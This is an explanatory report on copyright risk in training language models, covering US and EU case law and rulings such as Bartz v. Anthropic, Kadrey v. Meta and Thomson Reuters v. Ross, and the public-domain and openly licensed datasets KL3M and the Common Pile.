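# Training AI on Public-Domain Data to Reduce Copyright Risk

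## Copyright claims against AI developers, and which works are free to use

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, adapt, distribute and publicly perform or display a creative work. It arises as soon as an author writes the work down, without any application, and in most countries it outlasts the author by decades. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text from an enormous collection of writing. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. The developer has to copy the writing first, and much of it is under copyright. Authors, newspapers, music publishers and photographers have sued over this copying. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) reports nearly 200 lawsuits against AI companies, very few of which have been resolved.

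One way to avoid these disputes is to train on public-domain works, which nobody owns because their copyright has expired, never applied, or ended when the owner gave it up. Developers can also use openly licensed works. These are still under copyright, but their owners allow anyone to use, change and share them for any purpose, sometimes on conditions such as naming the author. Here, "open data" means both kinds. A model trained only on open data should, in principle, leave copyright owners with little to sue over, but its training data will lack most of what people have published since 1930.

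### Where a developer can infringe

A developer can infringe copyright when it acquires a work, when it copies the work for training, or when its finished model produces something too close to the original. Courts analyse these steps separately, so Anthropic, which makes Claude, could win on the training claim and still pay a large sum over how it had acquired works.

A developer can get training text by buying books, scraping web pages or downloading pirated files. Anthropic and Meta both used pirated files from shadow libraries, which are websites such as Library Genesis (LibGen) that offer millions of pirated books and papers for free. Meta downloaded its copies through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each downloader normally also uploads pieces to others. A company that downloads books this way may therefore also have distributed them, which is a separate infringement from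 copying them.

Training makes further copies. Engineers extract the text from its files, remove duplicates, split the rest into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word) and run these through the model. The model keeps a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts slightly with each batch of text. It can memorise passages, especially ones that recur in the data, but it does not store the texts as a library would.

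A model may reproduce a memorised passage word for word, but looser resemblance can also lead to a copyright claim. Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes a case that authors brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Judge Sidney Stein questioned the company's lawyers about ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin's fantasy novels and let the claim go ahead.

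In the newspapers' litigation against OpenAI, the company found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both figures can be right, because the first counts reproductions in the model's output and the second counts articles copied for training. One reproduction in more than 800,000 logs is evidence that the model seldom recites news articles, but it doesn't rebut the complaint about copying them for training.

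Open data removes most of the legal difficulty with acquiring works and training on them, since nobody can claim infringement over a copy of a public-domain book. The position on outputs is less clear. US law finds infringement only where someone has copied, so a developer has a good defence if its model had no access to a novel and happens to produce something similar. But training data can contain information about a novel without including the novel itself. Wikipedia's text is openly licensed and includes long plot summaries of George R. R. Martin's books, from which a model could probably learn enough to write a sequel with his characters. A user can also paste in a protected text and ask for an imitation, which using open training data does not prevent.

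### Statutory damages

US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages without proving actual loss. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work. It can award up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully, and as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing.

Congress wrote this scale with smaller infringers in mind. Applied to a training set it behaves very differently, because the total grows with the number of works and pays no attention to how little each one contributed. The list of books in Anthropic's settlement, which comes up again below, runs to about 482,000 titles. At the wilful maximum:

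482,000 works × $150,000 = $72.3 billion

Even at the $750 minimum, damages for the listed works would come to about $361 million, and the list is much shorter than the set of files that Anthropic downloaded. Before the settlement, Anthropic faced potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

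Much therefore depends on whether the infringement was wilful, which depends on what people inside the company knew. This is why OpenAI has fought to avoid giving the plaintiffs its lawyers' messages about deleting pirated data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that the messages could expose the company to billions in damages if they show that it knowingly broke the law.

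Copyright owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Most people who write blog posts and forum comments never register them. They can still register later and sue for actual losses, but those losses are usually tiny. The financial risk therefore comes mainly from books, newspapers and music, which are routinely registered. A developer that removed only those works from its data would remove a large share of this risk while keeping most of the web.

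### What US courts and agencies have decided

AI companies defend themselves in US courts by claiming fair use, which allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favors uses that judges call transformative, meaning that they put the material to a new purpose.

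*Bartz v. Anthropic* was the industry's first big win on generative AI and also its most expensive defeat. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated books. It had also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on each activity separately. He found that training on the books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic only replaced each paper copy with a searchable digital one and did not distribute it. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent "central library" was not fair use.

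Alsup went further in passing, writing that pirating books that were otherwise for sale was "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company immediately used the copies for training and then discarded them. But the passages in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) show that he did not decide the case on that rule. He could rule against Anthropic without it because the company had kept copies it never meant to train on again. The decision therefore left open whether a developer may download a pirated book solely to train on it.

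Facing a trial on damages, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors and publishers receive about $3,000 per book and had by then claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, according to *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The payment per book is four times the statutory minimum and one fiftieth of the maximum. The settlement covers far fewer books than the 7 million files, largely because many files were duplicates and only books with timely registration are included. Some owners opted out and are still suing.

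After the approval, an Anthropic lawyer said that the ruling on training "remains the law today", The Korea Times reported. That somewhat overstates the ruling's authority, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. If Alsup was right, though, the argument for open data is considerably weaker. A developer could buy a used copy of each modern book it wants, scan it and train on it. This costs much less than a licence and does not limit the model to old books.

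Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the books it used to train its Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 and decided to train on it in spring 2023, after staff escalated the question of licensing to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Chhabria ruled for Meta. Because Meta had put the books to such a different purpose, he reasoned, the authors could succeed only with strong proof that Llama damaged the market for their work, and they offered no meaningful evidence of that.

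The victory covers only those thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model can produce so many romances or spy novels that human authors lose sales, even if no output copies a particular book. Alsup had rejected the same idea, likening it to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will one day compete with authors. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because no schoolchild can produce millions of competing works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group quoted by Walled Culture, sides with Alsup and argues that the dilution theory would give publishers a veto over anything that might compete with their works.

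Market dilution is the larger worry for a developer choosing its data, because better evidence could reverse the result in the next case. A model trained on nineteenth-century novels and openly licensed stories could also flood the market for fiction, if it wrote well enough. Living authors would suffer the same loss of sales, but they would have no copyright claim because the developer never copied their work.

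Van der Sar writes in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the distribution claim over Meta's use of BitTorrent is the last part of *Kadrey* still before the court. Meta argues that any uploading was an integral part of a fair use. PayAuthors reported in *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) that Judge Chhabria has set trial for 3 May 2027 in a related case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media.

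In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on generative AI training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) summarizes the report as concluding that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not. The details lean towards copyright owners. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm, and it said that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh against a developer but not decide the question on its own. It considered the case for fair use strongest for research and analysis whose outputs do not compete with the originals, and weakest for commercial models that produce competing works.

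The Department of Justice took the opposite side in 2026. It filed a statement of interest in the suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The government uses such statements to give a court its view of a case to which it is not a party. In the main passages, quoted by Walled Culture, the department argues that excluding language-model training from fair use would be inconsistent with copyright principles, slow scientific progress, and threaten national security by giving foreign rivals an advantage. It also objects to compulsory payment, arguing that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives.

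Judge Stein is free to disregard all of this, and the argument about national security has little to do with the four fair-use factors. The argument about competition is more serious, because licensing does favour rich developers. But it supports open data as much as fair use, since a start-up can download a public-domain book for free. Chhabria had already rejected the fear that victories for copyright owners would stop AI development. He wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

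The New York Times case is now the main one to follow. It has been consolidated with other suits against OpenAI before Judge Stein in New York. OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 4 September 2026. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief arguing that training is not transformative, that a robust market in training licences already exists, and that knowing use of pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. Final briefs were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). On 3 November the technology industry's trade group, CCIA, still described the litigation in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) as the most important chance to resolve the question.

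The argument that lost training fees count as harm may do better in New York than in California, where Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected it as circular. They reasoned that an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one. New York's federal courts follow *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 appeals ruling that counted lost photocopying licence fees against fair use because a workable system for selling those licences existed. Each new deal between a publisher and an AI company makes the market for training licences look more like the one in *Texaco*.

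Other cases advanced in autumn 2026 but resolved little. In the music publishers' dispute with Anthropic over song lyrics, a California judge appeared open to a fair use defence at a hearing on 21 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On 4 November a federal judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend the complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported. An appeals court has also ruled against Ross, a defunct legal research start-up, but stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Lawyers are likely to test that distinction immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

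### The European exception for text and data mining

The European Union has no general fair use doctrine, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot forbid it. Anyone else, including companies, may also copy works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Reservations for online material must be machine-readable. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. Courts are still deciding how far they apply to AI. *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, records that Hamburg's appeal court placed the dataset of LAION, a German non-profit that compiles links to images for training, within the text and data mining exception. But a Munich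 court held in November 2025 that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. The practical difficulty for developers is finding and obeying reservations across millions of sites, some of which add them after the copying has taken place. Nobody can make such a reservation over a public-domain work.

### How works become free to use

Works most commonly enter the public domain when their copyright expires. In the United States, copyright in a work published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years and runs to the end of the calendar year. Works published in 1930, including Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* and William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, therefore entered the public domain on 1 January 2026. As of 2026, anything published in the US before 1931 is in the public domain there, and another year's works are added each 1 January. Copyright in newer works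 usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Terms differ between countries, so a book can be free to use in one and protected in another.

Some later books entered the public domain early. Until the 1990s, an American owner had to renew the copyright on an older work in its 28th year, and many did not. A US book published between 1931 and 1963 is in the public domain if nobody renewed its copyright. Confirming this requires checking old registration records title by title.

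Copyright also expires separately for each version of a work. A 1930 English edition of a Russian novel may be free to use while a 1990 translation of it is still protected, and a modern editor's introduction and notes have their own copyright. A developer that downloads classic books without checking the editions can collect protected material.

A second large supply is works that federal employees create as part of their duties, which US law does not protect by copyright. These include agency reports, congressional records and NASA's technical papers. Contractors can own what the government pays them to write, and the rule does not apply to state governments.

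Owners can also waive all copyright in a work, usually with CC0, a legal text from the non-profit Creative Commons. Where national law does not permit a waiver, CC0 grants an unconditional licence instead. Wikidata, the database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is available under CC0.

Works that anyone can read are not always free to use. The 1930 text of *The Maltese Falcon* is in the public domain in the US, so developers there may use it however they like. Wikipedia articles are openly licensed, which means their writers keep the copyright but let anyone reuse the text if they credit the writers and share any adapted version on the same terms. A news story on the BBC's website is publicly available but fully protected by copyright. AI companies often say that they train on publicly available data, a phrase that can include copyrighted work.

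Licences can mislead in a similar way, because the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or changes carry the same logo as the open ones and a similar abbreviation. A work under either restriction is not openly licensed in the sense used here, because its owner has not allowed every purpose. The conditions in open licences are also hard for a language model to meet, since it blends millions of sources and cannot readily credit the writers behind a given sentence. These conditions do not apply if training is fair use, because the developer then needs no licence, but otherwise they may apply in full.

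### Four ways to source training data

Most large developers have so far relied on fair use, which gives them the most text to train on but the least legal certainty. Under the reasoning in *Bartz*, the risk is modest for works that the developer obtained lawfully and serious for pirated ones. Under the reasoning in *Kadrey*, the risk depends on evidence of lost sales, which future plaintiffs will work hard to gather. A ruling against a developer would also come after the model had been trained, and nobody knows how to remove one book from a model cleanly.

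Licensing is safer for the works it covers, but it is slow to arrange at the scale of a training set, and many owners are impossible to find. A seller may also turn out not to hold the rights it sold, as when a publisher's old contracts never mentioned machine learning. Licensing also weakens everyone's fair use defence, including the buyer's own. As the dispute in New York shows, a developer that pays some publishers helps to prove that a licensing market exists and that it has harmed the publishers it did not pay.

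A developer that uses only open data does not need a fair use defence for most of its material. Its remaining copyright risk comes mostly from errors. Someone may have posted a copyrighted book under an open licence that the owner never gave, which is known as licence laundering. Good faith lowers the damages a developer owes but does not remove its liability. Quotations and illustrations inside an otherwise free document may also be copyrighted. These risks are much smaller than those of using a pirated library, and a developer can reduce them by checking its material. In exchange, it takes the commercial risk that its model will be worse than its competitors' models.

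Adding licensed books and news to open data keeps nearly all of the legal benefit and fills some of the gaps in modern subject matter. Adding scraped web pages makes the developer dependent on fair use again, though for fewer works and mostly for ones whose owners never registered them. Courts award damages per work, so 100,000 pirated novels expose a developer to the same damages whether they make up half of the training set or a thousandth of it.

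## Court opinions: Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the KL3M models

Judicial opinions are among the safest texts a developer can train on. The US Supreme Court held in *Wheaton v. Peters* in 1834 that nobody can own its opinions, and the same rule now covers other American courts. There are millions of opinions, mostly in careful, formal English. But Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, lost a copyright case because it had trained its product on Thomson Reuters' summaries of opinions, even though the product showed customers only passages from the opinions themselves. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

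### How Ross trained its search engine

Many American lawyers look up past cases on Westlaw, a subscription database that Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw prints headnotes above each opinion. Each headnote is a short summary of one point of law, with a link to the passage it comes from. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the opinion that decided the appeal, Westlaw's editors try to keep headnotes within 800 characters, generally follow the court's language, and add enough context for a reader who has not seen the opinion. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes but not in the opinions.

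Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain language and get back the passages that answered it. Ross already had about ten million court opinions to search, but it lacked examples of questions paired with good and bad answers, from which its software could learn to recognize relevant passages.

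Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to write those examples. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos, each with one legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For instance, if a headnote stated that a landlord who accepts late rent keeps the right to evict, the writers could ask whether a landlord gives up that right by accepting late rent. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage supported which point.

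Thomson Reuters had already refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*), but it continued to defend the case.

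### The 2025 ruling

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, left most of the case to a jury because he found that the two sides still disputed many critical facts (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2023). In February 2025, he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of the main questions without a trial.

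Bibas began with 2,830 headnotes. Ross's own expert had said that the matching memo questions closely resembled these headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and concluded that any reasonable juror would agree the memo writers had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

He also held that a headnote can have its own copyright even if it repeats the opinion word for word. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), he compared the headnote writer to a sculptor, who creates something new by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. This generous view of originality suggests that anyone who picks out the key sentence of a public-domain document could own the selection.

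Bibas found that the two fair use factors that usually matter most, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, favored Thomson Reuters. He found that the other two favored Ross, partly because its customers never saw a headnote. According to passages in Sookman (2025), he considered harm in two markets, one for legal research platforms and a potential one for "data to train legal AIs". Bibas thought it enough that the data market might develop, whether or not Thomson Reuters had sold anything in it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria later rejected this kind of argument as circular in the Anthropic and Meta cases.

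### Ross's arguments on appeal

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, but on narrower grounds.

Ross argued that Bibas's marble theory made no sense. In a passage of its brief quoted by Law360, Ross said that nobody owns a sentence in a judicial opinion, so copying it out on its own should not give anyone a copyright in it. The Third Circuit did not decide whether a verbatim headnote would be protected by copyright, because none of the 2,243 headnotes repeated an opinion verbatim. The judges found the headnotes original because the editors had chosen which legal point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase the result. They wrote that these choices showed the "requisite minimal 'creative spark'", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

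Another objection is based on the merger doctrine. Copyright does not cover an expression if there are very few ways to express the underlying idea, because otherwise an author could own the idea itself. Other legal research companies supported Ross on this point in the brief of the Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also argues that the court got merger wrong. The objection has some force, since an editor who must state a rule accurately, in 800 characters and close to the judge's wording, has little room to be creative. But Ross's own expert found that the 2,830 memo questions resembled the headnotes and differed from the opinions, so there was at least one other way to state each point.

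Ross's strongest argument was that it used the headnotes for a different purpose. Westlaw displays them to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and displayed public-domain text. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But she called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because the training was meant to help researchers find relevant law, just as Westlaw's headnotes do.

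Ross relied on earlier cases in which courts had allowed copying that the public never saw. Google scanned whole libraries to build Google Books, but people use its search tool to find books rather than to read them, and may then buy a copy. Software companies have copied rivals' programs because they had no other practical way to reach the unprotected parts that make two programs work together. But Ross could have had its contractors write questions directly from the ten million opinions it held, and Brinsa quotes the court's answer that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

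The court was also unmoved by the small share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes that Ross had taken, less than a tenth of one percent. It reasoned that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. On this point the Third Circuit was harder on Ross than Bibas had been. The only factor it gave Ross was the nature of the work, and only slightly, because headnotes are published and largely factual. It found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross also argued that its copying would widen access to the law. That argument would have been stronger if the headnotes had been the law, but the law was in the opinions, which were already free and which Ross had.

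### How far the ruling reaches

Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's system was not generative AI. It only returned existing passages. Alsup, by contrast, found Anthropic's training transformative largely because Claude writes new text, and the developer of a general chatbot can still make that argument. The Third Circuit's decision also does not bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing most of the large cases.

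Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, takes a broader view of the decision. The court's refusal to treat training as a purpose in itself is the part most likely to carry over to generative AI cases. A company that trains a chatbot on a medical publisher's reference works to sell answers to the doctors who use those works would look a lot like Ross, even if the chatbot worded every answer in a new way. A model trained on the same works to write poems would not, because its purpose would be different from the publisher's.

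The more practical warning for developers using open data is that Ross's problem lay in its memos, a small part of its training material that opinions outnumbered 400 to 1. Language models have a similar weak point in post-training, when developers use example questions and answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. A company could pretrain a model entirely on public-domain books, then buy a few thousand examples from a contractor who copied them out of a textbook. Outsourcing did not help Ross, which accepted on appeal that its contractors' copying counted as its own.

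### Copyright in material added to public-domain works

The same rule covers headnotes and the translations, introductions and notes in modern editions of old books. Whoever adds original material owns only that addition. Emily Wilson's 2017 translation of the *Odyssey* is under copyright because translating a poem involves creative choices in every line. Leslie Klinger's notes in *The New Annotated Sherlock Holmes* are also under copyright, although Arthur Conan Doyle's stories are now in the public domain in the US.

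A publisher's addition to an opinion must show some creativity to have copyright. In *Matthew Bender v. West* in 1998, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the same publisher's claim to the page numbers it inserted into opinions. Fixing misprints or scanning a page does not create a US copyright either. The harder cases fall between page numbers and essays, such as a one-line summary, a list of selected quotations or a subject index. After *Ross*, a developer should assume that a summary in someone's own words has copyright, however short and factual it is.

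Whether an addition to a legal text can be copyrighted also depends on who wrote it. Georgia's official legal code includes annotations that summarise relevant court decisions, much as headnotes do. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that these annotations could not be copyrighted because their legal author was a body acting for the state legislature. A private company that annotated the same laws on its own initiative could hold copyright in its notes.

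A developer that wants only the public-domain text must remove such additions before training. The Caselaw Access Project, a collection of US court decisions that Harvard Law School scanned from its library, leaves out headnotes that are still under copyright. Headnotes are fairly easy to remove because they appear in a regular place in law reports. With ordinary books, a developer could compare each file with a scan of an early edition and keep only the text that appears in both, but this would not catch new material in books that have no early scan.

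### Building codes that become law

Five months before the *Ross* decision, the same court had ruled for UpCodes, which had copied far more openly than Ross. ASTM International, a non-profit, writes technical standards and funds this work by selling and licensing them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* explains that lawmakers often make a standard compulsory by naming it in a law without reprinting it. Philadelphia, for example, adopted the International Building Code, which incorporates several ASTM standards. UpCodes, a for-profit website, posted the full text of those standards for free and sold subscriptions with extra features, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*.

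ASTM sued UpCodes and asked for an order to take the standards down while the case continued. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal, finding that UpCodes would probably win on fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) reports that the judges expected little effect on ASTM's market and gave weight to the public benefit of access to the law.

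Three weeks later the court asked both sides in *Ross* to explain how this decision affected their case. In June, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the decision required them to reverse Bibas (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). The comparison seems at first to favour Ross, because UpCodes showed entire standards to anyone who visited its site and Ross never showed anyone a headnote.

The best explanation for the different results is that people needed the exact text of the standards but not of the headnotes. A builder in Philadelphia has to follow the standard as written, so a paraphrase would be a poor substitute, whereas nobody has to obey a headnote. In *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, the Copyright Alliance objects that the court treated UpCodes's stated mission of improving access as the actual purpose of the copying. If that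 criticism is right, the two decisions are harder to reconcile, since Ross could describe its mission in much the same way.

The ruling concerned publication rather than training, came at an early stage of the case, and did not put ASTM's standards in the public domain. A developer that wants to avoid relying on fair use would have to leave the standards out of its training data. Its model might then learn from a city's laws that a building must meet a certain ASTM standard without learning what the standard requires.

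### KL3M: a dataset of government and legal documents

KL3M, short for Kelvin Legal Large Language Model, avoids Ross's mistake by going back to the original documents. It is a dataset and a small family of models, which the legal technology company 273 Ventures first developed and the non-profit ALEA Institute now maintains. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, set out three tests for choosing its sources:

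1. Was the material free of copyright from the start? Federal reports, statutes and judicial opinions pass this test.
2. If not, has it since entered the public domain? The dataset includes the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, for instance, in place of a recent one.
3. If it is still under copyright, does its licence or other terms of use allow model training without burdensome conditions?

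The third test is much stricter than the usual definition of open licensing. If a work requires attribution, KL3M accepts it only when a developer can realistically give it, for example by crediting the European Union once for all of its documents. KL3M rejects every share-alike licence, so it excludes Wikipedia, whose text almost every other developer has used.

Bommarito and colleagues fear that Wikipedia's licence would force a developer to release its whole model on the same terms as the articles, which few companies could accept. When they asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how to comply, it replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough and that many AI companies may be breaking the licence. A model cannot readily give more specific credit, so they left Wikipedia out of KL3M's training data.

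This is a cautious reading of the licence. Share-alike conditions apply to adapted versions of a work, and it is unclear whether a model is an adapted version of the articles it was trained on. But Bommarito and colleagues argue that even if fair use settles the copyright question, a developer could still face a separate claim for breach of contract. A company that already intends to publish its model on share-alike terms has much less reason to exclude Wikipedia.

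The dataset contains 132 million documents from 16 sources. Company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) make up most of the text, but the documents also include a 1951 handbook for loggers and food safety advice. The figures below group the token counts that Bommarito and colleagues estimated from a sample.

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Share of total | Main reason for including it |
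|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings to the SEC | 975 | 72% | Securities law and the terms of the SEC's database |
| Federal documents, websites, regulations and case law | 158 | 12% | Never under copyright |
| Patents and documents from federal depository libraries | 89 | 7% | Specific rules on patents and government publications |
| Federal court records | 71 | 5% | Government works, or a public-domain dedication |
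| EU and UK legal texts | 55 | 4% | Open licences |

The total is about 1.35 trillion tokens, including a selection of 580 billion prepared for immediate use in training. Only about 320 billion of the total pass the first or second test. Companies wrote the SEC filings, so these are not government works, and the companies may still hold copyright in them. The KL3M paper argues that securities law and the database's terms give the public sufficient rights. A lawsuit seems unlikely, because companies have to publish these documents and rarely sell them. But one could say the same of most web pages, which KL3M excludes.

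The court records raise a similar question. Many come from the RECAP Archive, where people upload documents they downloaded from the federal courts' paid system. The non-profit that runs the archive has dedicated the collection to the public domain, but it can give up only its own rights, and private lawyers wrote many of the briefs. A lawyer once sued Westlaw for copying briefs into its database. In 2014, a New York judge ruled that the copying was fair use, a defence Westlaw would not have needed if briefs were free of copyright.

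The paper also seems inconsistent about British material. It warns that the UK's Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis, yet it includes UK legislation under that licence. KL3M is still far safer than an ordinary web scrape, but the subtitle's phrase "copyright-clean" is too strong for the whole dataset.

### How well KL3M performs

There is much less evidence on the models' quality than on their legal status. The paper names two models, with 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Both are tiny compared with current chatbots. Bommarito and colleagues present them to show that the data can support small or specialised models, and they accept that the dataset alone "may not cover all use cases."

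Their measurements concern the documents. One is entropy, which measures how varied and unpredictable the tokens in a document are. The median is about 8.1 bits for depository library documents but only 6.3 for federal regulations, which suggests the regulations use a narrower range of language. But length explains part of this gap, because a document of 206 tokens, the median length for the regulations, cannot exceed about 7.7 bits even if every token is different. Entropy also does not measure whether a model trained on the text can answer a question correctly.

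A better test is to train identical models on different datasets. The Common Pile, which introduces a broader open dataset, did this, and its model scored higher than the one trained on KL3M. This is unsurprising, since company filings contain a lot about revenue and risk but very little about cooking, friendship or how people talk. KL3M is more promising for work with contracts and regulations, where its documents resemble what users will ask about.

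### What Fairly Trained certifies

In March 2024 KL3M became the first large language model certified by Fairly Trained. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former executive at the AI company Stability AI, founded the non-profit to identify developers that train on copyrighted work only with permission. A developer can qualify with data that is in the public domain, that it owns, or that it has suitably licensed, but it cannot rely on fair use. It must also show that it checks the rights to its data and keeps records of what it used.

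The certificate gives customers a reason to trust a model whose training data they cannot inspect, but it is much weaker than a legal guarantee. Fairly Trained assesses a written submission, so its decision depends heavily on what the developer knows and discloses. It does not promise to pay if a copyright owner sues, and a court could disagree with its view of a licence. The certificate also does not cover the model's capabilities or the effects of a customer training it further on other material.

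The Ross case shows how a problem could escape this kind of review. Ross could have accurately described its data as ten million public-domain opinions and 25,000 memos that it had paid a contractor to write. To find the infringement, a reviewer would have needed to ask where the contractor got its questions and then compare them with Westlaw.

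## The Common Pile: models trained on public-domain and openly licensed text

KL3M covers law, government and business well but almost nothing else. The Common Pile, released in June 2025, is a much broader collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that includes research papers, computer code, encyclopedias, forums, old books and government documents. Its team also trained two models, both called Comma, that are large enough to compare with early versions of Meta's Llama.

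EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, spent two years building the Common Pile with the University of Toronto, the Allen Institute for AI, the software company Hugging Face and other partners. EleutherAI's earlier dataset, the Pile, became a standard source of training data for open models after its release in 2020. But it included nearly 200,000 pirated books, and copyright complaints later forced copies offline.

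### What the dataset contains

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 sources totalling about 7.6 terabytes of text, which the paper rounds up to eight. Any work in the public domain or under an open licence was eligible. The paper's standard for open licences allows share-alike terms, so the Common Pile includes Wikipedia, which KL3M leaves out.

The table groups the sources by type. The last column shows how much of each type went into the shorter Comma training run, which used about a trillion tokens.

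| Type of text | Collected (GB) | Left after filtering (GB) | Tokens used in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 4,775 | 260 | 130 |
| Patents, court decisions and other government text | 1,172 | 789 | 85 |
| Wikipedia and other wikis | 528 | 71 | 100 |
| Research papers | 371 | 351 | 344 |
| Web pages and news | 260 | 58 | 88 |
| Old books | 244 | 137 | 21 |
| Forums and chat | 165 | 135 | 203 |
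| Video transcripts | 22 | 19 | 5 |
| Open textbooks and academic books | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Question-and-answer sets and similar tasks | 7 | 3 | 5 |

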